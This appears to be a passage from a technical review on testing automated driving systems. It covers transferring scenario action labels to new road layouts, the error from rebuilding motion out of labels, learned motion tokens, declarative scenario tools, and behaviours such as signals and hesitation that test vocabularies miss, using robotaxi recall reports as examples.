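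Neis and Beyerer discuss the opposite case, in which a manoeuvre has to cover a longer distance on the new road. The tester can stretch the manoeuvre, repeat it or raise the speed, but Neis and Beyerer found no systematic check of any of these methods against real driving. A plausibility check should therefore cover more than physical limits. For the roundabout, the tester could compare the speeds and braking rates with those of drivers recorded on roundabouts of a similar size.

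The labels survive to different degrees:

| Vocabulary | The other car at the T-junction | The other car on the roundabout |
|---|---|---|
| Hartjen and colleagues, speed | Decelerate, keep velocity | Unchanged |
| Hartjen and colleagues, road | Follow lane, approach junction, cross junction | "Follow lane" survives; the others depend on what counts as a junction |
| de Gelder and Op den Camp | Going straight, oncoming | "Going straight" if the ring counts as a road; nearly oncoming at first, then crossing |
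| SDL | Drive towards, drive across | "Drive" survives; "cross" fits poorly because the paths join |
| OpenSCENARIO DSL | `change_speed`, `keep_speed` | Same actions, new route |
| TAP | Straight, maintain speed | Aggressive left turn, maintain speed |

The speed labels transfer best because they don't refer to the road. The direction tag is awkward to apply because the car's heading keeps changing on the ring. When the car starts to brake, it is pointing almost opposite to the ego vehicle's direction, and when it reaches the southern arm, it is at a right angle to that direction.

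Software can't yet generate simulations for every type of road from a general description. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) presents the first open-source tool that turns abstract OpenSCENARIO DSL descriptions into concrete simulations, but its developers say that supporting roads other than motorways will need further research.

### Whether a roundabout is one junction or several

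De Gelder and Op den Camp suggest treating a large roundabout as several junctions close together and a small one as a whole. They give no size at which to switch, and the choice changes the labels completely. For a roundabout with four arms and traffic on the right, the results are:

| Where the driver leaves | Treated as one junction | Treated as four junctions |
|---|---|---|
| First exit | Turn right | Turn right, turn right |
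| Second exit | Cross | Turn right, pass one arm, turn right |
| Third exit | Turn left | Turn right, pass two arms, turn right |
| Back where they came from | U-turn | Turn right, pass three arms, turn right |

The second method, which treats a roundabout as a series of small junctions, has no left turns. A database that uses both methods would therefore give misleading totals for left and right turns. The heading rule of Hartjen and colleagues would add to the confusion, because with a low threshold it could count a car that merely passes an arm as turning left. If each small junction covers 10 m of a ring with a 15 m radius, such a car changes its heading by 38°.

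Treating a roundabout as a whole is convenient for describing routes. *Scenario Generation in Roundabouts with Adjustable Interaction Intensity* (2026) divides a German roundabout into four sectors and gives each vehicle an entry sector and an exit sector, which makes 16 possible pairs. The method also stores the route's shape separately from the vehicle's progress along it, so the timing can vary on the same route.

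A route doesn't show which other cars the driver had to respond to. In *Hierarchical Adaptable and Transferable Networks (HATN) for Driving Behavior Prediction*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021) break a drive through a junction into a series of interactions, each at a point where two paths conflict. At each point, the driver chooses a gap between other cars. The method describes a gap partly by how far its front and rear ends are from the conflict point. In their roundabout data, one driver yields to one car, then goes ahead of a second and later a third that is just entering.

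A database could store the entry and exit arms for the route and a list of conflict points for the interactions. This description works the same way whether the map shows a roundabout as one junction or four. Testers could then count left turns and encounters separately, without deciding how large a roundabout must be before it becomes several junctions.

### Driving on the other side

In a country that drives on the left, the ego vehicle crosses oncoming traffic when it turns right. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a set of driving questions about different countries, describes the British right turn as the mirror image of the American left turn. A tester who moves the example to Britain therefore has to swap every left and right, including the sectors of SDL's position compass and its headings of 90° and 270°. If the tester mirrors the road but forgets to change the action label, the ego vehicle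 turns left and the test passes without the vehicle ever crossing the oncoming lane. A label such as "turn across oncoming traffic" would need no change.

Mirroring changes the geometry but not how drivers behave. *GeoDrive-Bench* describes turning drivers as waiting longer in China, because of crossing bicycles, and choosing gaps cautiously in Japan. These descriptions are not measurements, but they are a reason to take parameters from local data. *Scenario-Transferable Semantic Graph Reasoning for Interaction-Aware Probabilistic Prediction* (2020) reports that its model worked on a new road layout with the same speed limit, but warns that it might do worse in another country, where people drive differently.

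Two recent studies took driving models trained on American cities and tested them in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. In *TerraZero* (2026), a model trained only on maps of American cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, and one also trained on Singapore scored 0.748. The researchers conclude that the first model had learned to follow the lanes rather than to keep right.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned by imitating drivers in Boston. In Singapore, it reached its destination in only 42% of runs. The researchers then let copies of the model practise together in a simulator built from Singapore's map, speed limits and traffic density. The success rate rose to over 90%, although the model had seen no recordings of drivers in Singapore. The 42% doesn't show how much of the difficulty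 came from switching to driving on the left, because the two cities' road layouts also differ. The improvement suggests that much of what drivers do differently in a new city follows from the map.

### How well published transfers have worked

The difficulties in reusing actions often lie in the details of the motion. Neis and Beyerer describe a 2017 study by Heinz, Remlinger and Schweiger, who transferred a simplified profile of a car's sideways position in its lane to another road. The result was unrealistic because a driver's position in the lane depends on how sharply the road curves. Rong and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping every car exactly on its path, but their scenarios contain no drivers who cut a corner.

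In *Causality-based Transfer of Driving Scenarios to Unseen Intersections*, Glasmacher, Schuldes and colleagues (2024) tried to model how the road affects the driver. They used inD, a set of drone recordings of four German intersections. From three turns at two of the intersections, they fitted a network of probabilities that links 15 parameters, including features of the junction and the presence of other road users. They then generated left turns for a third intersection, whose recordings they had not used for fitting.

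The generated paths looked plausible and were distributed across the lane much like the real ones, but they varied less at the tightest part of the turn. Tests that use them would therefore miss drivers who turn unusually wide or tight. Glasmacher and colleagues also found that drivers approached more slowly and kept closer to the middle of the lane when another road user was in conflict with them. Moving a car from an empty junction to a busy one should therefore change its motion, even if the two junctions have the same shape. The researchers expect transfer to work only where the same causes have similar effects in both places.

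The study by Wang, Sun and colleagues is a direct test of the move from an intersection to a roundabout. They trained a model at an intersection with five arms and applied it unchanged to a roundabout with eight. The table gives the average displacement error over the next 3 s:

| Version of the model | Intersection | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|
| Past positions only | 0.88 m | 2.92 m |
| With speed and heading added | 0.63 m | 2.20 m |
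| Also predicting changes in position, with aligned positions | 0.41 m | 0.94 m |
| Full method, including the driver's choice of gap | 0.30 m | 0.82 m |

Changing how the model represented positions brought the largest improvement on the roundabout, reducing error by 57%, but the full method's error there was still 2.7 times as large as at the intersection. Training data with few roundabouts can cause more obvious failures. *Beyond Features* (2025) shows a scene in which a model trained on Argoverse 2, which contains few roundabouts, struggles to keep its predicted paths on the road.

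Differences between datasets can also cause poor results when a model is transferred to a new road layout. *Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* (2026) tested a model trained on NGSIM, an older set of recordings, on a Chinese motorway merge. The average error was 4.12 m over the first second. A car would have to brake or accelerate at more than 8 m/s² to end up that far from where a constant speed would have taken it, so differences in the data probably caused much of the error. After further training on a different Chinese merge from the same drone data, the error fell to 0.87 m, although the model had still not been trained on the test layout.

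Ranjan and colleagues ran the most systematic recent test, using five intersections with traffic lights in Florida. They trained a model on four intersections and applied it to the fifth, leaving out each intersection in turn. At four of the five, the transferred model predicted vehicles' paths over 10 s better than a model trained on that intersection's own data. However, the local models had little training data, only 19 to 84 minutes of traffic per site. The transferred model also required the new site's stop lines, signal states and typical paths, which were computed from local tracks. The researchers did not measure how much recording is needed to compute those paths.

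A small amount of local data often helps. Further training on 1,000 short samples from the new site improved the transferred model at three of the five Florida intersections. *HERMES* (2026) reports a similar benefit for a model that predicts conflicts between road users. Trained at one intersection and applied directly to another, the model found 79% of the conflicts, but 34% of its warnings were false. Mixing recordings from the second intersection into the training data improved the results at every proportion tested.

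These tests transferred learned models of motion rather than lists of labels, so they don't show how often a label such as "cross junction" stays correct on a new road. Researchers could measure this by labelling the same drivers' movements by hand at several types of junction and comparing those labels with the ones the transferred definitions produce.

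## Turning actions back into motion and measuring the loss

To run a test from a list of actions, a simulator has to turn each action back into positions and speeds. The rebuilt motion can differ from what the driver did, even on the original road. The discretisation loss is the difference between a road user's real motion and the motion that engineers can rebuild from its labels and parameters.

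### From "decelerate" to a moving car

A simulator moves time forward in short steps, often of 0.1 s or less. At each step, it updates the car's speed and position:

new speed = old speed + acceleration × length of step

new position = old position + average of old and new speed × length of step

The oncoming car in the left turn starts at 14 m/s and brakes at 1.3 m/s². In the first 0.1 s step, it slows to 13.87 m/s and moves forward 1.39 m. After 40 steps, it has slowed to 8.8 m/s and covered 45.6 m. A simulator that held the speed from the start of each step constant throughout that step would put the car 0.26 m too far ahead.

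The word "decelerate" contains no number, so the simulator has to get the acceleration from somewhere else. Suppose it uses a value that is wrong by e. After t seconds, the speed is wrong by e × t. This speed error grows steadily from zero, so its average over the period is half its final value, which gives:

position error = ½ × e × t²

An action that lasts twice as long therefore ends with four times the position error.

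*Trajectory-to-Action Pipeline (TAP)* labels any acceleration from −1.37 to +1.56 m/s² as "maintain speed", which includes the oncoming car's gentle braking at 1.3 m/s². If a simulator converts that label to zero acceleration, the car's position is wrong by ½ × 1.3 × 4² = 10.4 m after 4 s.

| | Recorded car | Car rebuilt from "maintain speed" |
|---|---|---|
| Speed after 4 s | 8.8 m/s | 14 m/s |
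| Distance covered in 4 s | 45.6 m | 56 m |
| Position after 4 s | 4.4 m before the crossing point | 6 m past the crossing point |
| Time to reach the crossing point | 4.5 s | 3.6 s |

The rebuilt test poses a different danger from the recorded situation. If the ego vehicle reaches the crossing point after 4 s, the front of the oncoming car in the rebuilt test is already 6 m past that point, so a car 4.5 m long has just cleared it. In the recorded situation, the oncoming car is still 4.4 m away and arrives half a second later, so the rebuilt test can hide the mistake of crossing at that moment. For an ego vehicle that tries to go first, the rebuilt test is harder than the real situation and can exaggerate a mistake, because the oncoming car arrives 0.9 s sooner.

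The label "decelerate" covers everything up to emergency braking, so it would not necessarily be more accurate. If the simulator used a default deceleration of 2 m/s², the car would travel only 40 m, 5.6 m too little.

TAP's most detailed labels do give some information about how hard a car brakes. The oncoming car's label changes from "maintain medium speed" to "maintain slow speed" after 2.9 s, when its speed drops below 10.2 m/s. Someone who knew that the car started at 14 m/s could work out its average braking rate, (14 − 10.2) / 2.9 ≈ 1.3 m/s². But the labels don't include the starting speed, and many cars never cross a speed threshold. Two cars that start side by side at 17 m/s can both be labelled "maintain medium speed" throughout and still be 23 m apart after 4 s.

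### How many labels would be enough

Suppose the tester wants the rebuilt car to be within 0.5 m of its real position after 4 s. The acceleration can then be wrong by at most 0.0625 m/s², because ½ × 0.0625 × 4² = 0.5. If each label covers a range of accelerations and the simulator uses the middle of the range, the largest error is half the width of the range, so each label can cover 0.125 m/s². Covering the range from hard braking at −8 m/s² to strong acceleration at +4 m/s² takes 12 / 0.125 = 96 labels.

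The number depends heavily on how long the action lasts:

| Duration of the action | Range each label can cover | Labels from −8 to +4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2 m/s² | 6 |
| 2 s | 0.5 m/s² | 24 |
| 4 s | 0.125 m/s² | 96 |
| 8 s | 0.031 m/s² | 384 |

When a long action is cut into short pieces to save labels, the speed error at the end of each piece carries over into the next. If all four one-second pieces are wrong by 1 m/s² in the same direction, the car ends up 8 m from where it should be, just as it would after one four-second action with the same error. Short pieces help only if each label is chosen to correct the error left by the previous ones.

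A list of 96 speed labels would also be hard to use. Few people could say what "decelerate 52" looks like, and the number of possible two-action sequences to cover would rise from 16 to 9,216. It is simpler to keep the word "decelerate" for searching and counting, and to store the braking rate of 1.3 m/s² as a parameter.

### Attaching numbers to actions

An average braking rate does not capture when the driver brakes. In the earlier example of uneven braking, the oncoming driver loses 5.2 m/s over 4 s, either all in the first two seconds or all in the last two. The car travels 40.4 m in the first case and 50.8 m in the second. A simulator that brakes evenly gives 45.6 m in both cases, so its position is off by 5.2 m even though the average rate is correct.

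Early braking has more effect because the car then spends more of the period at the lower speed. For a period of length T:

distance = starting speed × T − speed lost × (T − average time of braking)

The average time at which the car brakes is 1 s for the early braker, 2 s for the even one and 3 s for the late one. Storing this extra number would put the car in the right place after 4 s in all three cases, though its position could still be somewhat off before then.

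Lane changes need a parameter for their duration because a tester can't work it out from the vehicle's speed. Lüttner and colleagues found no correlation between the two on German motorways. Trucks drove more slowly than cars but took slightly less time to change lanes, 6.36 s on average, compared with 6.73 s for cars in the same aerial recordings. If a simulator starts a lane change at the right moment but makes it 2 s too short, the car crosses the lane marking about 1 s early.

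Hartjen and colleagues use more flexible descriptions. Among the 13 parameters for each manoeuvre are four control points, which define a Bézier curve:

b(t) = (1 − t)³b₀ + 3(1 − t)²t b₁ + 3(1 − t)t² b₂ + t³b₃

where t runs from 0 to 1. The car starts at b₀ and ends at b₃. The two points in between pull the curve towards them, so they can make a turn wider or move the braking earlier.

It is difficult to generate new versions of a manoeuvre from few recordings. Hartjen and colleagues had recordings of only five oncoming cars that crossed the junction and six that turned right. They fitted a normal distribution to each parameter and drew 100 versions of each manoeuvre. They drew each value independently because they had too few cars to estimate how all 78 possible pairs of the 13 parameters vary together.

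Drawing the speed at each control point independently can produce unrealistic motion. In the published figures for cars that crossed the junction, the speed at the third control point had a mean of 3.0 m/s and a standard deviation of 8.71 m/s, so about 37% of draws would be negative. The other control points usually keep the car's actual speed above zero, but in about 4% of draws it would be negative roughly two-thirds of the way through the curve, and the car would briefly drive backwards. In the recordings, an unusually low value at one control point probably went with a high value at its neighbour, and independent draws lose that connection.

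Hartjen and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. They did not measure how far the curves deviate from the recorded motion, so the method's discretisation loss is unknown.

### Comparing generated scenarios with real ones

De Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric*, derived the parameters from the recordings. Their data came from 63 hours of driving by 20 drivers, who followed a set route in the same car. It contained 1,150 cases of a vehicle in front slowing down and 289 cut-ins.

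Each slow-down was described with 53 numbers: the acceleration of the vehicle in front at 50 moments, the duration, the starting speed and the time gap to the ego vehicle. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, then finds the average scenario and the main patterns in which scenarios differ from it, in order of importance. Adding the right amount of each pattern to the average approximates any recorded scenario. The first four patterns account for 90.4% of the variation in slow-downs, so four numbers can largely replace the original 53.

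Using too few patterns loses detail. Using too many makes it hard to estimate which combinations of values are realistic, since the data become thinly spread. To find a good number, the researchers generated 10,000 new scenarios and scored them with their scenario representativeness metric:

M = D(test, generated) + 0.25 × [D(test, generated) − D(training, generated)]

D is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one set of scenarios would have to change to become the other. The training set contains the 80% of recordings used to build the generator, and the test set contains the rest. The second term penalizes copying, and is large when the generated scenarios are much closer to the training set than to the test set. A lower score is better.

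The best number of patterns was four for slow-downs and three for cut-ins. Replaying randomly chosen training recordings scored 0.97 for slow-downs, worse than the 0.84 for newly generated ones, because replays add no variety. The researchers also tried fixed curve shapes, such as a speed that falls along a sine curve:

| Description | Slow-downs | Cut-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns found in the data | 0.84 | 1.30 |
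| Fixed curve shapes | 2.65 | 1.70 |

Both rows use the same method to estimate how likely each combination of values is. With other methods, the best scores for fixed shapes were 2.31 and 1.67. The fixed description of a slow-down also had four parameters, so its poor score comes from the choice of parameters rather than their number. The comparison somewhat favours the patterns, because singular value decomposition minimises error in the same weighted units that the metric uses to measure distance.

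The patterns are also harder to understand than a braking rate. Increasing the first pattern by one unit shortens the slow-down by 1.5 s, lowers the starting speed by 15 km/h and widens the time gap by 0.28 s. A tester who wants the same situation with harder braking therefore can't get it by changing a single number. With only four patterns, the rebuilt acceleration is smoother than the original, so brief, sharp braking may disappear.

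### Whether the test result changes

A set of rebuilt scenarios can look realistic overall and still change which tests an ADS passes. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, checked this for a cut-in, a cut-out and a slowing vehicle in front, the three situations in UN Regulation 157, which governs the approval of automated lane keeping systems.

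The researchers selected 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs and 482 slow-downs from the motorway recordings in *The highD Dataset*. None of the recordings contained a collision, so they made them harder by starting each one at ten different time gaps, from 2 s down to 0.2 s. This gave 16,630 simulations of recorded motion. They then replaced the other vehicles' motion with versions rebuilt from parameters and ran the simulations again.

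Four simple driver models took the place of the ego vehicle. The three pass criteria were no collision, a time to collision that stays above 1 s, and a limit on how difficult it becomes to avoid a crash by braking. The researchers compared the results using the F1 score, which combines the share of real failures that the rebuilt tests found with the share of failures in the rebuilt tests that were real.

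For slow-downs, the regulation describes the vehicle in front by its starting speed, final speed and average braking rate. This description is nearly the same as the label "decelerate" with one parameter. It generally did poorly, mainly because the rebuilt tests missed failures that occurred with the recorded motion. Averaging probably removes the hardest moment of braking, which is often the one the following driver fails to cope with. A sine curve also did poorly. Five parameters derived from the data gave the best results for every model and criterion.

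Adding the average acceleration of the vehicle changing lanes helped in cut-ins. Treating the lane change as instantaneous usually produced many false failures, since the ego vehicle had less time to react. In cut-outs, the results depended strongly on the driver model. For the two models that anticipate danger earliest, a description with constant speeds and an instantaneous lane change missed so many failures that its F1 score was almost zero. For the other two, only the descriptions that included average accelerations did well.

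Some of the scores are weak evidence of the quality of the rebuilt motion. One driver model failed two of the criteria in 4,819 of the 4,820 slow-downs with recorded motion, so almost any rebuilt version would have produced the same result. Another model collided in only six, so missing one of these collisions in the rebuilt tests would mean missing 17% of them.

No published experiment appears to have run a complete ADS on both recorded and rebuilt versions of the same motion. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) called a comparison of different parametrisations "highly desirable". The four driver models react to other vehicles by simple rules, and a complete ADS could be more or less sensitive to small changes in motion than they are. A developer could test this by repeating the 2024 experiment with its own software. De Gelder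 and Op den Camp recommend that the UN regulation require applicants to justify their choice of parameters, taking into account the system, the type of scenario and the criteria.

Differences between the simulator and the real world can also change results. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a study that repeated simulated tests in a real environment. In that study, 62.5% of the scenarios that were unsafe in simulation led to real collisions, and 93.3% of the safe ones stayed safe. These figures measure the effect of moving from simulation to reality, not how much a test changes when a label replaces the recorded motion.

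### Learned motion vocabularies

Researchers who predict and simulate traffic also use fixed vocabularies, but theirs contain hundreds or thousands of very short movements called motion tokens. A model learns to choose the next token for each road user, much as a language model chooses the next piece of a word.

*MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023), an early example from Waymo, used two tokens per second. Each token gives the change in a road user's movement since the previous half-second, with 13 options along each of two axes, or 13 × 13 = 169 tokens in all. A zero on both axes means the road user repeats its last movement and so keeps its speed and direction. The oncoming car in the left turn covers 1.3 × 0.5² = 0.325 m less in each half-second than in the one before.

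These tokens therefore work much like accelerations. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) gives the example of a sequence meaning "maintain speed, accelerate, maintain speed". Two cars with this sequence end up in different places if they start at different speeds, so rebuilding the motion requires the starting speed as well as the tokens.

To convert a recorded path into tokens, Seff and colleagues' program chooses the token at each step that brings the car closest to its next recorded position. If one token leaves the car slightly too far ahead, the next tends to correct it, so a sequence of short motions can stay accurate without a very large number of tokens.

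Trajeglish extended the approach to simulating many road users together, and *SMART* (2024) added tokens for the road. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, describes the main trade-off. Finer tokens reduce rounding errors but make sequences longer, so they require more computation and the model's own mistakes can build up over more steps.

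The remaining rounding errors can be small. *AutoVLA-D* (2026) reports tests of K-disks, a method that builds a vocabulary from recorded movements that are not too similar to one another. On trajectories not used to build the vocabulary, the errors ranged from 7.1 to 13.5 cm with 384 tokens and from 4.7 to 7.1 cm with 768. These errors are far smaller than the 10.4 m error from "maintain speed", but the tests appear to concern the ego vehicle's planned path, so the errors for other road users may differ.

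A larger vocabulary does not always produce better simulations. *TrajTok* (2025), a report on an entry in a Waymo simulation challenge, found that the score for K-disks changed only slightly with vocabulary size, from 0.7414 with 1,024 tokens per type of road user to 0.7446 with 2,048 and 0.7429 with 3,072. The entry's own method, which relies less on the exact movements in the data, worked best with about 8,000 tokens for vehicles and 2,000 to 3,000 for pedestrians and bicycles.

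How much a person can understand from the tokens depends on how the researchers made them. *SceneStreamer* (2025) combines 33 accelerations with 33 yaw rates to make 1,089 tokens. The accelerations run from −10 to +10 m/s² in steps of 0.625, so the closest match to the oncoming car's braking is −1.25 m/s². Repeating that token for 4 s would put the car 0.4 m too far ahead. *Adv-BMT* (2025) uses the same 1,089 tokens but reduces such errors by trying all of them at every step and keeping the one that best matches the next recorded state.

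A person can still read a token like this as "brake at 1.25 m/s² without turning", and a program can translate it into "decelerate" using a threshold the tester chooses. Steering is much coarser, with neighbouring yaw rates about 0.098 rad/s apart, seven times the peak yaw rate of an average motorway lane change. To reproduce such a lane change, the sequence would have to mix straight steps with turns sharper than the real ones.

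Other vocabularies have no such built-in meaning. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) divides trajectories into half-second pieces, groups similar pieces and stores each piece as the number of its nearest group. A reader has to look up a token such as 417 to know what the car did. If another team builds its groups from different data, its token 417 will probably be a different movement.

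Measuring coverage by counting token sequences would also be impractical, because even with the 169 tokens of MotionLM, a four-second motion has about 6.7 × 10¹⁷ possible sequences. Motion tokens are useful for storing and generating movement, but testers still need named actions to search a database or compare test sets. They could store a name such as "decelerate" for people to read, along with the tokens or the original trajectory for the simulator.

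### One description, many motions

A tester who doesn't need to rebuild a single recorded motion can instead write a declarative scenario, which states conditions that the motion must meet and lets software find motions that fit. For the left turn, the scenario could require the oncoming car to be travelling at 14 m/s when it is 50 m from the crossing point, and at 8.8 m/s four seconds later.

Many motions meet these conditions. If the car only brakes or holds its speed, and never brakes harder than 8 m/s², it can cover anything from 36.9 to 54.3 m in the four seconds. At the shortest distance, the car is still 13 m short of the crossing point, and at the longest, it has already passed it. This spread would be a serious loss when trying to reproduce a recording, but it is useful when looking for variations that an ADS handles badly.

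*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* describes how RoadLogic, the open-source tool for OpenSCENARIO DSL, finds such motions. The tool first turns the description into a chain of conditions that the vehicles must meet in order. A logic solver then plans the scenario on a grid of cells, each one metre long and one lane wide. Speeds on the grid are whole numbers, so with one-second steps a car can slow by 1 or 2 m/s in a second but not by 1.3. A motion planner turns the grid positions into smooth driving, and a monitor checks whether the finished run still meets the original conditions.

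The developers generated ten runs from each of seven motorway descriptions, and all 70 met the conditions in their descriptions. But the runs for each description were very similar, because the solver tends to change only the end of the last plan to make a new one. When the developers chose starting distances and other values at random, the runs varied more, but some broke the conditions and others timed out. RoadLogic also starts every vehicle from a standstill, so the oncoming car in the left turn would need a run-up to reach 14 m/s.

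The developers measured variety by comparing which grid cells the vehicles occupied at any time during the run. This measure mostly captures differences in route and, as the developers acknowledge, can miss differences in speed. If the oncoming car drives along the same lane to the same end point, early and late braking fill the same cells and count as identical, even if only one is safe for the ego vehicle.

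A run can also meet every condition without being what the writer meant. The description of overtaking required one car to start behind another in the same lane, then be to its left, and finish ahead of it in the same lane. In one run, the car in front also moved into the left lane, so the two ended up in the right order without proper overtaking. The developers fixed this by requiring the slower car to stay in its lane. Such a run can be a useful discovery, but only if someone looks at it, because the monitor has already accepted it.

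The ego vehicle's behaviour also varies, so even a perfectly rebuilt oncoming car may pass before a cautious ego vehicle reaches the junction, and the planned encounter never happens. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (Rong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by changing the other vehicles' behaviour during the run. Each vehicle follows a sequence of named manoeuvres with continuous parameters such as speed. If the planned encounter is about to fail, the program can change a vehicle's speed, give it a new route or assign its role to another vehicle.

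Suppose the ego vehicle is running one second late, so the oncoming car should take 5.5 s instead of 4.5 s to reach the crossing point. If the program has this information from the start, it can keep the "decelerate" action and its 4 s duration and change only the braking rate parameter, from 1.3 to 1.9 m/s².

Rong and colleagues compared their program with three other methods in six kinds of scenario, including an unprotected left turn. They divided each scenario into three stages and counted how many took place when each of two simple driver models drove the ego vehicle. Their program completed all three stages in every scenario with both models. In the left turn, a scripted method based on OpenSCENARIO DSL averaged one stage, even after the researchers searched for better settings.

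Adjusting the motion keeps the encounter intact, but it makes results harder to compare. The program directs the other vehicle towards a likely collision, so it may choose braking rates that real drivers seldom use. Two ADSs can also face quite different motions in nominally the same test. A tester who uses this method should therefore save the motion from each run with its result and check the braking rates against recorded traffic.

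## Finding behaviour the vocabulary leaves out

Behaviour that has no label will probably never get into the tests, even with better parameters for "decelerate". De Gelder and Op den Camp always derive test cases from their scenarios, and they accept that those scenarios won't cover everything that happens on real roads.

A fixed vocabulary may lack actions for some movements, such as a U-turn, or for signals and hesitation, such as using an indicator or creeping forward. Even if it includes every action, a road user may perform them without reacting to the ego vehicle.

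### Movements without a label

Hartjen and colleagues include a U-turn in their catalogue. De Gelder and Op den Camp have a tag for swerving, which they define as a significant sideways movement short of a complete lane change, for example to pass a cyclist. *Scenario Description Language (SDL)* lists neither as a manoeuvre. Its "turn left" ends in a road to the car's left, so it doesn't fit a U-turn.

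SDL has no label for U-turns or running off the road, though the California DMV crash report form for automated vehicles lists both as possible movements before a collision. *From Maneuver to Mishap* (2025) reviews research on U-turn crashes.

A writer can probably describe a swerve in SDL, because a condition on the sideways distance between two road users can end a manoeuvre early. The car begins a lane change to the left, abandons it after 1 m, then begins one to the right and abandons that too. The motion looks roughly right, but a count of the manoeuvres will wrongly include two lane changes.

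In SDL, pedestrians and animals share a list of 10 actions, compared with 33 for vehicles. They can walk, run or slide, each combined with "towards", "cross" or "away", and they can stop. The list has no label for a person who falls over or bends down to pick something up. WMG doesn't define "slide" where it introduces the list, so it could mean slipping on ice or gliding past on a skateboard. Cyclists get the vehicle list because WMG classes bicycles as vehicles. De Gelder and Op den Camp plan separate trees of tags for pedestrians and cyclists because they move differently from cars.

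Some movements are awkward to describe with any of these lists. On 11 December 2023, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck was driving straight along the centre turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the robotaxi's lane. Several minutes later, a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo explained in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) that its software predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks.

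Waymo doesn't give the angle or explain how the prediction went wrong, but a simple calculation shows how such an error could arise. If a program assumes that vehicles move in line with their own length, and the pickup travels at 10 m/s while angled at 10° to the lane, the program would predict a sideways shift of 10 × sin 10° ≈ 1.7 m every second. That is enough to cross a 3.5 m lane in about two seconds, but the real pickup didn't move sideways.

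De Gelder and Op den Camp's tags would describe the pickup as "oncoming" and "reversing". Together, these tags are accurate, because a car that faces the ego vehicle and reverses is moving in the same direction as the ego vehicle. But no tag records the pickup's angle or that another vehicle is pulling it.

The collisions were prediction failures in an ADS, and they do not prove that a test vocabulary was at fault. Nor do the other incidents in this section, because none of the reports explains how the company labelled road users in its tests.

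### Signals and hesitation

De Gelder and Op den Camp tag only steering and speed. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI models understand traffic rules, has a much broader list. Its 23 actions consist of 11 driving manoeuvres, three actions for parking and yielding, and nine for lights and the horn, such as indicating, flashing the headlights, switching on the hazard lights and honking.

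Ma and colleagues took their rules from the driving manuals and traffic codes of five countries, so their list is strongest on behaviour that rules mention. It has no label for a driver who hesitates, and none for hand gestures, even though their order of priority puts commands given on the spot above traffic lights.

Gestures cause problems for automated vehicles on real roads. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. SDL would give an officer who stands still and raises a hand the same label, "stop", as someone waiting for a bus.

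School buses pose a similar problem. A bus at the kerb has the label "stopped" whether or not its lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, but other drivers have to wait only when it is signalling. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* concerns robotaxis that moved off while a bus was still signalling. Waymo knew of 12 citations between September and November 2025, and no collisions. It updated the software, but violations continued. Wilson (2026) reports in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, is investigating.

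Signals need their own list, separate from movements, because a driver can signal one thing and do another. In the left turn, the oncoming car may turn right or drive straight on, with or without indicating right. A tester needs all four versions, and the dangerous one is when the car indicates right but drives straight on. Specifying every signal in every test would be excessive, though, because nine signals that can each be on or off give up to 512 combinations for a single movement.

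Hesitation is harder to identify because it consists of ordinary movements. On 8 April 2025, a robotaxi from the American company Zoox collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) traces the problem to situations in which the robotaxi is driving at over 40 mph and another vehicle edges out of a driveway towards its lane, then stops. The software could make "an inaccurately confident prediction" that the other vehicle would pull out, and plan the robotaxi's path accordingly. By the time the other vehicle had stopped, it could be too late to avoid a collision.

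SDL can describe the car in the driveway as "drive towards" followed by "stop", repeated as needed, but each sequence has only one ending. If the creeping car pulls out in every test, an ADS that always predicts pulling out will pass them all. The tester needs pairs of tests that begin identically, with the car stopping in one and continuing in the other.

A program that labels recordings can also miss creeping. A car that never exceeds 1 m/s never changes its speed by more than 3.6 km/h, well below the 10 km/h threshold that Bao and colleagues use.

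In SDL, "walk towards", "stop" and "walk away" fit a pedestrian who steps into the road and back, but they also fit one who walks up to the kerb, waits and turns back without leaving the pavement. The scenario writer has to add the pedestrian's position to tell the two apart.

### Scripted and reactive road users

A scripted road user follows its list of actions whatever the ego vehicle does, unless the writer included a trigger for that case. In the left turn, suppose the ego vehicle pulls out two seconds after the oncoming car starts to brake, then stops in the oncoming car's path. The oncoming car is 24.6 m from the crossing point and travelling at 11.4 m/s. If it follows the script, it keeps braking gently to 8.8 m/s and hits the ego vehicle.

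A real driver would probably react. If the driver takes one second to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s², the car stops about 5 m short of the crossing point. The scripted test therefore produces a crash that an attentive driver would have prevented. But the reactive test ends without a collision even though the ego vehicle forced someone to brake hard, so a tester who uses reactive drivers should record how hard they braked and count severe braking as a failure of the ego vehicle.

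SDL allows both scripted road users and surrounding traffic without individual scripts. WMG recommends scripting the road users that directly influence the ego vehicle, and the triggers in those scripts can depend on what the ego vehicle does. For the surrounding traffic, the writer gives only general properties such as speed, volume, and start and end points, and an AI model or camera recordings can supply the individual movements.

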